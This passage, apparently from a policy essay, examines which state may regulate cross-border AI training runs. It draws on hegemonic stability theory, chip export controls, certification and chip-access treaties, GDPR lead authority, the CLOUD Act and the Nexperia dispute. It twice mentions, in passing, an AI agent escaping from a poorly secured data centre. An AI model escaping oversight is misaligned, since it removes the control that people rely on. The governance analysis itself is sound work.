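This result depends on the three states reaching an agreement. In the basic system, if the first two pay, the third keeps its full gain of 5, more than either payer has left. Each state would therefore prefer the other two to pay, and the talks could fail. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accept Snidal's claim that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but they find his defence of it unsound and offer a different model.

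Snidal also points out that the theory assumes the issue is a public good, which is only partly true of AI training. An inspection in California that stops an agent from escaping protects Australia whether or not Australia helped pay for it. But a data centre's operator can refuse to rent chips to a customer, and two developers cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once. Authority over a training run is also hard to share. If Malaysia orders an operator to continue a run and the United States orders it to stop, the operator can obey only one of them.

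### When other countries copy the dominant centre

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, explains how financial rules spread from the United States and the United Kingdom. Her model starts with a rule that the dominant financial centre adopts for domestic reasons and will not withdraw. The outcome then depends on whether other countries gain by copying the rule and whether the centre is harmed if they don't.

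Rules on bank capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, spread mainly through market pressure. The United States cared about foreign rules because a failing foreign bank could harm the American banks it dealt with. Other countries had a reason to adopt similar rules because banks under weak rules looked like risky partners. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on an approach, and central bankers from the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, adopted a version in December 1987. By 1994, all 129 countries in a survey had capital requirements, and 92 per cent reported using a similar method. International bodies mostly provided information and training.

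Controlling money laundering required much more pressure, because banking secrecy earns a country money, and earns it more when other countries give secrecy up. A 1988 American law threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American payment system if they did not record large cash deposits. It achieved little, partly because officials feared that foreigners would retaliate or build alternatives to the American system. In 1989 the rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws and publicly criticises those with weak laws. Turkey changed its law under this pressure, but many other countries still had not when Simmons wrote.

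Accounting rules for publicly traded companies spread with hardly any pressure. Foreign companies wanted to list their shares in New York, where the regulator insisted on American accounting. Under American rules, Daimler-Benz's 1993 profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. The United States had little reason to push other governments to adopt its rules, since poor accounting abroad did it little harm.

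Simmons expects little harmonisation when other countries have no reason to copy a rule and the dominant centre suffers no harm if they don't. The table sorts AI rules into her four outcomes.

| Do others gain by copying? | Does divergence harm the centre? | What Simmons expects | AI rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rule spreads through markets, with technical help from an institution | Security standards that protect a model's parameters from theft |
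| No | Yes | The centre applies political pressure, often through an institution | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies |
| Yes | No | The rule spreads through markets with little organisation | Standard formats for documenting a model |
| No | No | Countries mostly keep their own rules | Environmental assessments for data centres |

Limits on chip rentals resemble the rules on money laundering. If most countries turn Chinese developers away, those that still accept them can charge more. The United States believes the rentals threaten its security, and in Simmons's model, expecting harm is enough to make the centre act. Chinese developers can also move their rentals from one country to another, as money launderers change banks. Simmons expects a centre with this problem to work through a multilateral institution, because pressure on one country only shifts the business elsewhere.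 The United States has so far relied mostly on its own licences, so its approach is closer to the failed banking law of 1988 than to the Task Force.

Rental limits do not belong in the first row, because the reward for adopting them, continued access to American chips, depends on an American licence. A well-capitalised bank gained its partners' trust without needing American approval. If the United States stopped requiring licences, host states would lose most of their reason to turn Chinese customers away.

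Security standards belong in the first row because both the host state and the United States have a stake in them. Developers want operators who can protect their models from theft, so a host state would gain from good standards even if the United States did not ask for them, and the theft of an American model would harm the United States. A common documentation format saves developers work, but a different format abroad does little harm to American interests. Finland gains nothing by copying American environmental law, and the United States is not harmed if Finland keeps its own.

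General safety rules for training are harder to place because the United States has no mandatory federal rule for others to copy. If Congress required safety tests during training, some host states might attract developers by not requiring them, and an agent that escaped there could harm Americans, which would put the tests in the second row. But if the European Union required the same tests as a condition of sale, host states could attract developers by offering them, and the rule would move to the first row. A market state can therefore change host states' incentives even if it has few chips.

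### Chips as a means of pressure

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a state at the centre of an economic network can coerce others. Many networks grow unevenly, with most traffic passing through a few hubs. A state with effective jurisdiction over a hub can collect information about the people who use it (the "panopticon effect") and shut its opponents out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States has used both against terrorists and to stop the spread of weapons.

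The American licences for chips create a chokepoint. Sellers must collect data centres' customer records, which gives the United States information that Malaysia's trade ministry lacked. The proposed Chip Security Act would also make BIS require location tracking for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, according to Mondaq, and senators put a version into the annual defence bill.

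American companies design nearly all the advanced AI chips used outside China. The United States is also well ahead in computing capacity. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. According to the study of 775 data centre projects, the United States could have jurisdiction over up to 80 per cent of AI data centres, including those abroad.

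But the United States does not control the whole network. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to many of their products, but enforcement is much easier when the Taiwanese and Dutch governments cooperate. Allies apparently do not already agree with the American rules, since another bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would require them to match American controls on chipmaking equipment or face American controls that apply in their territory.

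### What American dominance has achieved

The behaviour of host states supports the theory. Malaysia told data centre operators within days to comply with the remote access rule, and the United Arab Emirates promised security changes in return for chips, both without a treaty or a court ruling.

This evidence fits Gilpin's version better than Kindleberger's. In Kindleberger's version, the leading power bears more than its share of the costs. But the United States has offered Malaysia no compensation for lost business, and the Emirates promised to finance data centres in America as well as their own. The United States also does not pay for an international inspection system that would protect other countries from dangerous training runs.

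However, American policy has been too unstable to fit either version of the theory. Keohane, in a passage that Cohen quotes, summarised the theory as predicting strong regimes with rules that are "relatively precise and well obeyed". The United States gave up the AI Diffusion Rule about four months after issuing it and took another eighteen months to replace it. In December 2025, before the replacement, it approved sales of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China. A Malaysian operator that planned a data centre around any one of these policies could have found the plan out of date before the centre opened.

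Simmons assumes that other countries' reactions will not make the dominant centre withdraw its rule. The Diffusion Rule does not fit that assumption well, because a new administration dropped it after protests at home and abroad. The change of president may have mattered more than the protests, but either way other governments learned that an American chip rule might not last. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports another sign of disorder. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said of it, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

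The United States has also threatened countries it needs as partners, as when Trump linked chip exports to foreign digital rules. Such coercion is consistent with Gilpin's theory, but it gives allies a reason to look for other suppliers, and the stability the theory predicts depends on allies staying with the United States.

The two main American initiatives for friendly countries offer more inducements. One of them, the American AI Exports Program, grew out of a July 2025 executive order and invites groups of companies to offer foreign customers a full package of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with possible help from federal lenders. A country that buys the package becomes more dependent on American suppliers, which increases the leverage that Farrell and Newman describe.

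Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of governments that want secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing power for AI. Its first meeting included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. The group's founding declaration is not legally binding and has no procedure for deciding which member may regulate a training run.

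Singapore is a member of Pax Silica but is still subject to the American licence requirement for advanced chips. Pax Silica could become for chips what the Financial Action Task Force is for banking if its members agreed on common checks and reviewed one another's enforcement. Smaller countries would then have some say in rules that the United States now writes alone. But China is not a member, so the group could not settle China's objections.

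### Chinese chips and countermeasures

American pressure depends on the lack of a good alternative to American chips, and China is trying to provide one. In 2025 Huawei began delivering its Ascend 910C in quantity. Published estimates put the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers at about four-fifths of an H100's. In May 2025 Huawei researchers reported that they had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend processors. This shows that Chinese companies can train a large model without American chips, but not whether they can do so as cheaply or reliably.

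Other evidence from that year suggests they could not. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had about that many at a single site in Memphis. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and both reports are more than a year old.

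Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia in 2026, despite the legal risk and the distance, which suggests that they could not buy enough equally good chips at home. But the November rule may strengthen Huawei, because Chinese developers that lose their rented chips will need replacements.

The earlier debate about American decline shows the risk of judging too soon. The American share of world output fell from a third in 1950 to less than a quarter by 1975, and most specialists concluded that American dominance was ending. Cohen explains that they had mistaken Europe's and Japan's recovery from the war for a lasting trend. Keohane later conceded that the title *After Hegemony* was premature. A few successful Chinese chips are likewise weak evidence that American control is about to end, especially while Chinese factories cannot meet demand at home.

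Chinese chips have so far made little headway in Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. BIS had warned that month that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, since Huawei had probably developed them with American technology. The quick withdrawal suggests that the Malaysian government feared for the country's supply of Nvidia chips, although it said only that the project was private.

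China also controls a hub, because it refines most of the world's rare earths. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign goods that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and said it would review exports for advanced chips case by case. The rules applied to companies outside China and closely resembled the American method that Chinese officials condemn as long-arm jurisdiction. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries. The United States, though dominant in chips, therefore had to bargain with a rival that dominates a different part of the supply chain. China has threatened further countermeasures over remote access.

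### Compliance without agreement

A government complies with a rule when it does what the rule requires. It accepts another state's right to regulate only if it would still recognise that right when it could disobey without consequences. Malaysia's ministers have promised to comply, but they have not said that American law ought to govern what a Malaysian operator rents to a Chinese customer. Keohane's definition of cooperation includes adjustment under pressure, so it covers Malaysia's conduct, even though expectations about who may decide have not converged.

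In international law, a practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Malaysia's compliance out of concern for its chip supply would therefore not help establish a general American right to regulate rented chips. The Emirati arrangement is closer to an agreement, since both governments negotiated conditions and announced them together. But it covers one set of projects, and the Emirates did not accept that the United States may regulate all AI training on their territory.

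Miller and Kagan (1997), in *The Great Powers and Regional Conflicts*, found a comparable limit in security disputes. They examined great powers' involvement in Eastern Europe and the Balkans from the end of the Napoleonic wars to the 1990s. In their framework, a dominant power can contain a conflict between smaller states but does not remove its causes. Great powers can reduce the conflict itself if they cooperate, but they make it worse if they compete. The framework concerns wars, and Miller and Kagan present their seven historical cases as illustrations, so applying it to AI is only a hypothesis.

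A dominant power may settle other countries' disputes in its own favour. *Introducing Hegemonic-Mediation*, an essay on wars of secession, criticises mediation theorists for relying on superpowers without examining their geopolitical interests. Suppose Singapore and Indonesia disagreed over who should inspect a training run that used data centres in both countries. The United States could end the dispute within days by threatening to withhold chips from whichever country rejected its proposal. It would probably favour the government that shared more information with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even if the other had the better legal claim. Research on biased mediators suggests that this kind of pressure might still produce an agreement, but it does not address the essay's concern about whose interests the agreement serves.

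The difference between compliance and agreement will matter most if Chinese chips become good enough to replace American ones. Miller and Kagan expect small states to gain more freedom to act when two great powers of similar strength compete for them. Malaysia could then ask both suppliers for better terms, or let Chinese developers train on Huawei chips in Johor while American companies used Nvidia chips nearby. The United States might still claim authority over the Huawei chips because of the technology used to make them, but it could no longer enforce that claim simply by refusing to sell Malaysia more American chips.

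## Treaties, tribunals and certification schemes for deciding who regulates

A host state that follows American rules because it needs American chips may stop following them when it finds another supplier. Governments could instead agree in advance which of them regulates a training run, and researchers have proposed treaties that might do this. Two working arrangements, one for personal data in Europe and one for emails stored abroad, show how governments have settled similar questions about companies that operate in several countries.

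### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the licensing of developers to them. The proposal excludes military AI and has five steps:

1. Governments, companies and researchers agree on minimum standards for developing and using advanced models.
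2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organisation examines the law and the regulator, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
4. Certified countries refuse products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to send them chips.
5. The organisation may later make these trade restrictions a condition of certification.

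Step five discourages members from leaving enforcement to others, because a member that trades with violators risks losing its own certificate.

The standards could require licences for developers, for large data centres and for models trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations. They could also forbid data centres from renting chips to unlicensed developers. With the chips and speed assumed earlier, the hypothetical training run in Johor would pass 10^24 operations in about 35 hours.

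Civil aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. National authorities enforce its standards. The United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet them. The two rivals therefore apply the same standards without either accepting the other's authority.

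The model from finance is the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' laws on money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

The proposal is less clear about who regulates when a training run crosses borders. Its import rule would require AI to be "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction", which suggests that the host state regulates. But it leaves penalties for a developer to the developer's home state, and it does not discuss cases such as a Chinese developer training a model in a Malaysian data centre. On a strict reading, both countries would need certificates.

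A large power might refuse to join the scheme. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have similar interests in aviation safety, but Trager and colleagues concede that their interests in AI diverge, and that the strict version of the scheme could fail if a key market left. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 50 in the United States, 30 in the European Union and 20 elsewhere, and would save 35 by training in an uncertified country. If both large markets enforce the import rule, training there would lose the developer 80 in earnings, so it trains in a certified country. If the United States leaves, the developer would lose only 30, so it does better by training in the uncertified country.

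The organisation would also need to know what happens at training sites, but governments fear that foreign inspectors would take home technical secrets. The proposal therefore leaves inspections to national regulators. This protects secrets, but the organisation then depends on information from the regulator it is grading. It might also struggle to keep its standards current. If a developer found a way to use 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that once took 10^25, its government might not want to tell rivals why the threshold should fall.

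Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets governments brief its director general and a few staff in private. They expect this to reduce the problem without solving it.

### Chips only for countries that regulate

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes controls that would apply earlier, when a country buys the chips. An international agency would monitor large projects and data centres and might eventually inspect them. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. The agreement is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

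Unlike an import ban, restricting access to chips affects developers that never sell their models abroad. It also needs fewer participating countries, because the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Belfield thinks members would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted developers with weak rules, as a tax haven attracts companies with low taxes.

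He also warns that the agreement would encourage smuggling and the development of rival chips, and that buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. That might make agreement easier, but it would leave out the government most likely to dispute an American claim of jurisdiction over Chinese developers. Inspections would also take time to set up. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not adopt its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

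When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the United States would now be demanding regulation it does not have itself.

Washington could still adopt part of the idea without a treaty. When it reviews chip licences for Malaysia and the other four listed countries, it could also consider whether the host state supervises large training runs. Malaysia would then have a reason to regulate safety as well as identify Chinese tenants.

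### The lead authority in European data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the lead over a company that handles personal data across the European Union to the regulator in the country of its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. That regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the regulators, settles the dispute by a binding vote. In an emergency, another regulator can act on its own territory for up to three months.

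Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission has taken the lead in regulating AI training. In March 2024, Meta told the commission that it planned to train a language model on public posts by adults in Europe. Meta paused the plan in June after the commission acted with the support of Hamburg's regulator, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*.

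Ireland's Data Protection Commission then asked the European board for an opinion, which the board issued in December. Meta changed its plan, for example by making it easier for users to object and removing some identifying details from the data. The commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) raised no objection to training from 27 May 2025, but required a report on the safeguards by October.

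Hamburg's data protection authority was less satisfied. After the Irish statement, it sent Meta a hearing letter, a possible first step towards emergency action, according to the blog post *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*. It decided against emergency action within days, after a court in Cologne refused to stop the training.

Ireland acted faster against the social network X, which had used European posts to train its chatbot, Grok. In August 2024 the regulator used its power to go to the Irish High Court for the first time, and X agreed to stop the practice permanently, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says X also deleted the data it had already processed, though deleting posts does not remove what a model has learned from them. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened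 a wider inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok. The regulator can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). The inquiry was not among the four the regulator concluded in 2025, judging by the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* that it had "not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of personal data, but that it saw no need to intervene further at present.

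Ireland influenced these training runs without entering a data centre. xAI, which develops Grok, has its main training site in Memphis, Tennessee, but Ireland had jurisdiction because the posts at issue came from Europeans and X's European business was in Dublin. The lead rule also meant that Meta and X did not have to negotiate separately with every national regulator. The rule gave Ireland no control over a run that used no European personal data.

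A lead regulator may be lenient with companies that bring its country jobs and tax revenue, and critics have long accused Ireland of this. Ireland has imposed 4.04 billion euros in fines since 2018, which weakens the accusation, but other regulators are partly responsible for that total. In 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp at most 50 million euros. The European Data Protection Board told it to reconsider, and in 2021 Ireland fined WhatsApp 225 million.

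EU members could accept a foreign lead regulator because they already shared a statute, a court that could correct mistakes and a board that could outvote the lead regulator. The United States, China and Malaysia share none of these. Even the EU chose a different system for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission supervises centrally.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data in Ireland. The American government answered that Microsoft could access the emails from its offices in the United States. Ireland told the courts that it would consider a request under its treaty with the United States on criminal evidence.

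A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, and the Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. A month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which made the place of storage irrelevant. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot without ruling on whether the location of the server or of the company should count.

The Act also allows agreements under which police in one country can send an order directly to a provider in the other. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. The agreements cover serious crime, and a partner government qualifies only if it protects privacy and civil liberties.

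Both sides had something to gain. British police often needed messages held by American companies, but American law had barred those companies from handing over the contents directly. Sharing also meant giving up little, because a provider can copy an email for foreign police and keep the original.

Records of a training run meet the second condition because a Malaysian operator, for example, could give China, the United States and the European Union the same log of how many chips a customer used. Governments cannot similarly share the authority to stop the run. An agreement like those under the CLOUD Act could therefore help governments check what happened, but it would not determine which government may stop the run.

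The first condition is harder to meet. Washington wants to know who rents chips in Johor, but Malaysia has no comparable need for records from American data centres, so Washington would probably have to offer something else, such as reliable chip licences. The existing agreements would also do little for Australia after the Medicare breach, because they cover data that providers hold for users and do not let Australian orders target Americans or American companies.

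### What international courts can decide

The International Court of Justice could rule on whether a state exceeded its jurisdiction if the states involved consented. States can consent to a single case, or in advance through a treaty or a general declaration. The United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, and neither China nor Malaysia has one in force. Malaysia and Singapore agreed to let the court decide who owned the island of Pedra Branca, and it ruled in 2008. They could do the same for a dispute over a training run that used data centres in both countries. The European Union could not be a party to such a case because only states can be.

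The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states concerned, as it did on climate change. The opinion could clarify how the grounds of jurisdiction apply to AI training, but it would not be binding.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) decides whether a trade restriction breaks its members' commitments. China complained there about American chip controls in December 2022, and the case has not produced a ruling. The United States relies on an exception for action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may review how a government uses this exception, but the United States maintains that each government judges its own security. A state that loses can block the result by appealing, because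 the appeals body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

The security exception would probably not cover a ban on AI from uncertified countries if the aim were ordinary public safety. Trager and colleagues expect such a ban to rely on the exceptions for protecting life and health and to face a "necessity test". A panel would weigh the importance of the goal, how far the ban serves it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available.

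The obvious milder alternative to a ban is to test the finished model, wherever the developer trained it. Having that option would be a strong argument against a ban aimed at biased or unreliable products. The argument would be weaker if the danger arose during training, because a test at the border would come too late to prevent, for example, an agent escaping from a poorly secured data centre.

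### Nexperia and investment arbitration

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring its own claim against the state where it invested. The state promises to treat investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. It also agrees to arbitration in advance, so it cannot refuse when a dispute begins.

The main example from the chip industry is Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 emergency law to limit the influence of Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, because it feared that technology and production would move to China. An Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and Wingtech lost control of the company. China temporarily banned exports from a Nexperia factory there, which threatened carmakers with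 shortages, according to IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026).

In May 2026 Wingtech was preparing arbitration against the Netherlands over losses, its own and its investors', that it puts at more than 8 billion dollars. Turner (2026) reported in December that the case had begun, in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*. The lawyer Onno Hennis doubts that Wingtech will recover the full amount (Techzine, *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*). Wingtech would have to show that the government in effect expropriated it, and the Netherlands can argue that the court's measures caused the loss.

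Wingtech has also sued in Dongguan, China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion). The suit relies on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets companies challenge discriminatory foreign measures in Chinese courts (Techzine, *Wingtech sues Nexperia for €1 billion*). The defendants include Nexperia (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*).

Nexperia responded with its own $2 billion claim in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese business and Zhang Xuezheng, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations and said in early November that it had not yet received a formal summons, Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026) reports.

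The Dutch and Chinese courts could reach opposite results, and neither has to follow the other. The arbitrators could order the Netherlands to pay, but they would not decide whether the Netherlands or China may regulate Nexperia.

A similar claim over Johor would probably be against Malaysia. If Malaysia closed a Chinese-owned data centre to enforce a US rule, the owner could seek compensation from Malaysia under an investment treaty, but not from the United States, where it would have no investment. A Chinese developer that had only rented chips for three months would have a weaker case, because arbitrators often require a longer commitment before they treat a contract as an investment.

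### Who would lead in Johor

The proposals and the two working arrangements lead to different conclusions about who may regulate the hypothetical training run, in which a Shanghai developer rents American chips in Malaysia and sells the model in Europe.

| Rule | Who leads | Reason | What others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification by place of training | Malaysia, if certified | The computers are there | The EU can refuse the model if Malaysia loses its certificate |
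| Chips conditional on regulation | Malaysia, with an international agency checking | Malaysia needs the chips | The United States and other suppliers can stop later shipments |
| Lead authority at the developer's main establishment | China | The headquarters in Shanghai directs the run | The others can object, if they have a board that can outvote China |
| Agreements like those under the CLOUD Act | Nobody | The agreements cover only records | Each partner can order the operator to disclose them |

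Malaysia is the most promising choice for lead regulator. Its officials can enter the building and stop the machines, and China's protests against the American rule imply respect for the host state's authority. The United States would be unlikely to accept China as the lead, but it might accept Malaysia if there were outside checks. If Malaysia lacked the specialists, it could ask the certifying organisation to monitor the run on its behalf, a service that Trager and colleagues propose for smaller countries.

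This would work only if some Chinese developers could qualify even though China is outside the scheme. The members could allow this by letting Malaysia license the developer for work in Malaysia. Malaysia would decide first, but the European Union would keep its power over sales in Europe, and the United States could still refuse to supply more chips.

The host rule works less well when a developer divides a run between countries. In the earlier example of a Canadian developer, 40 per cent of the calculations took place in Norway, a third in Chile and the rest in Kenya, so one model would have three leads. Canada would be the better choice. But if any division moved the lead to the home state, a developer could escape a strict host by sending 5 per cent of the work to another country. A treaty could prevent this by giving the lead to any host with more than half of the calculations, and to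 the developer's home state only when no host has that much.
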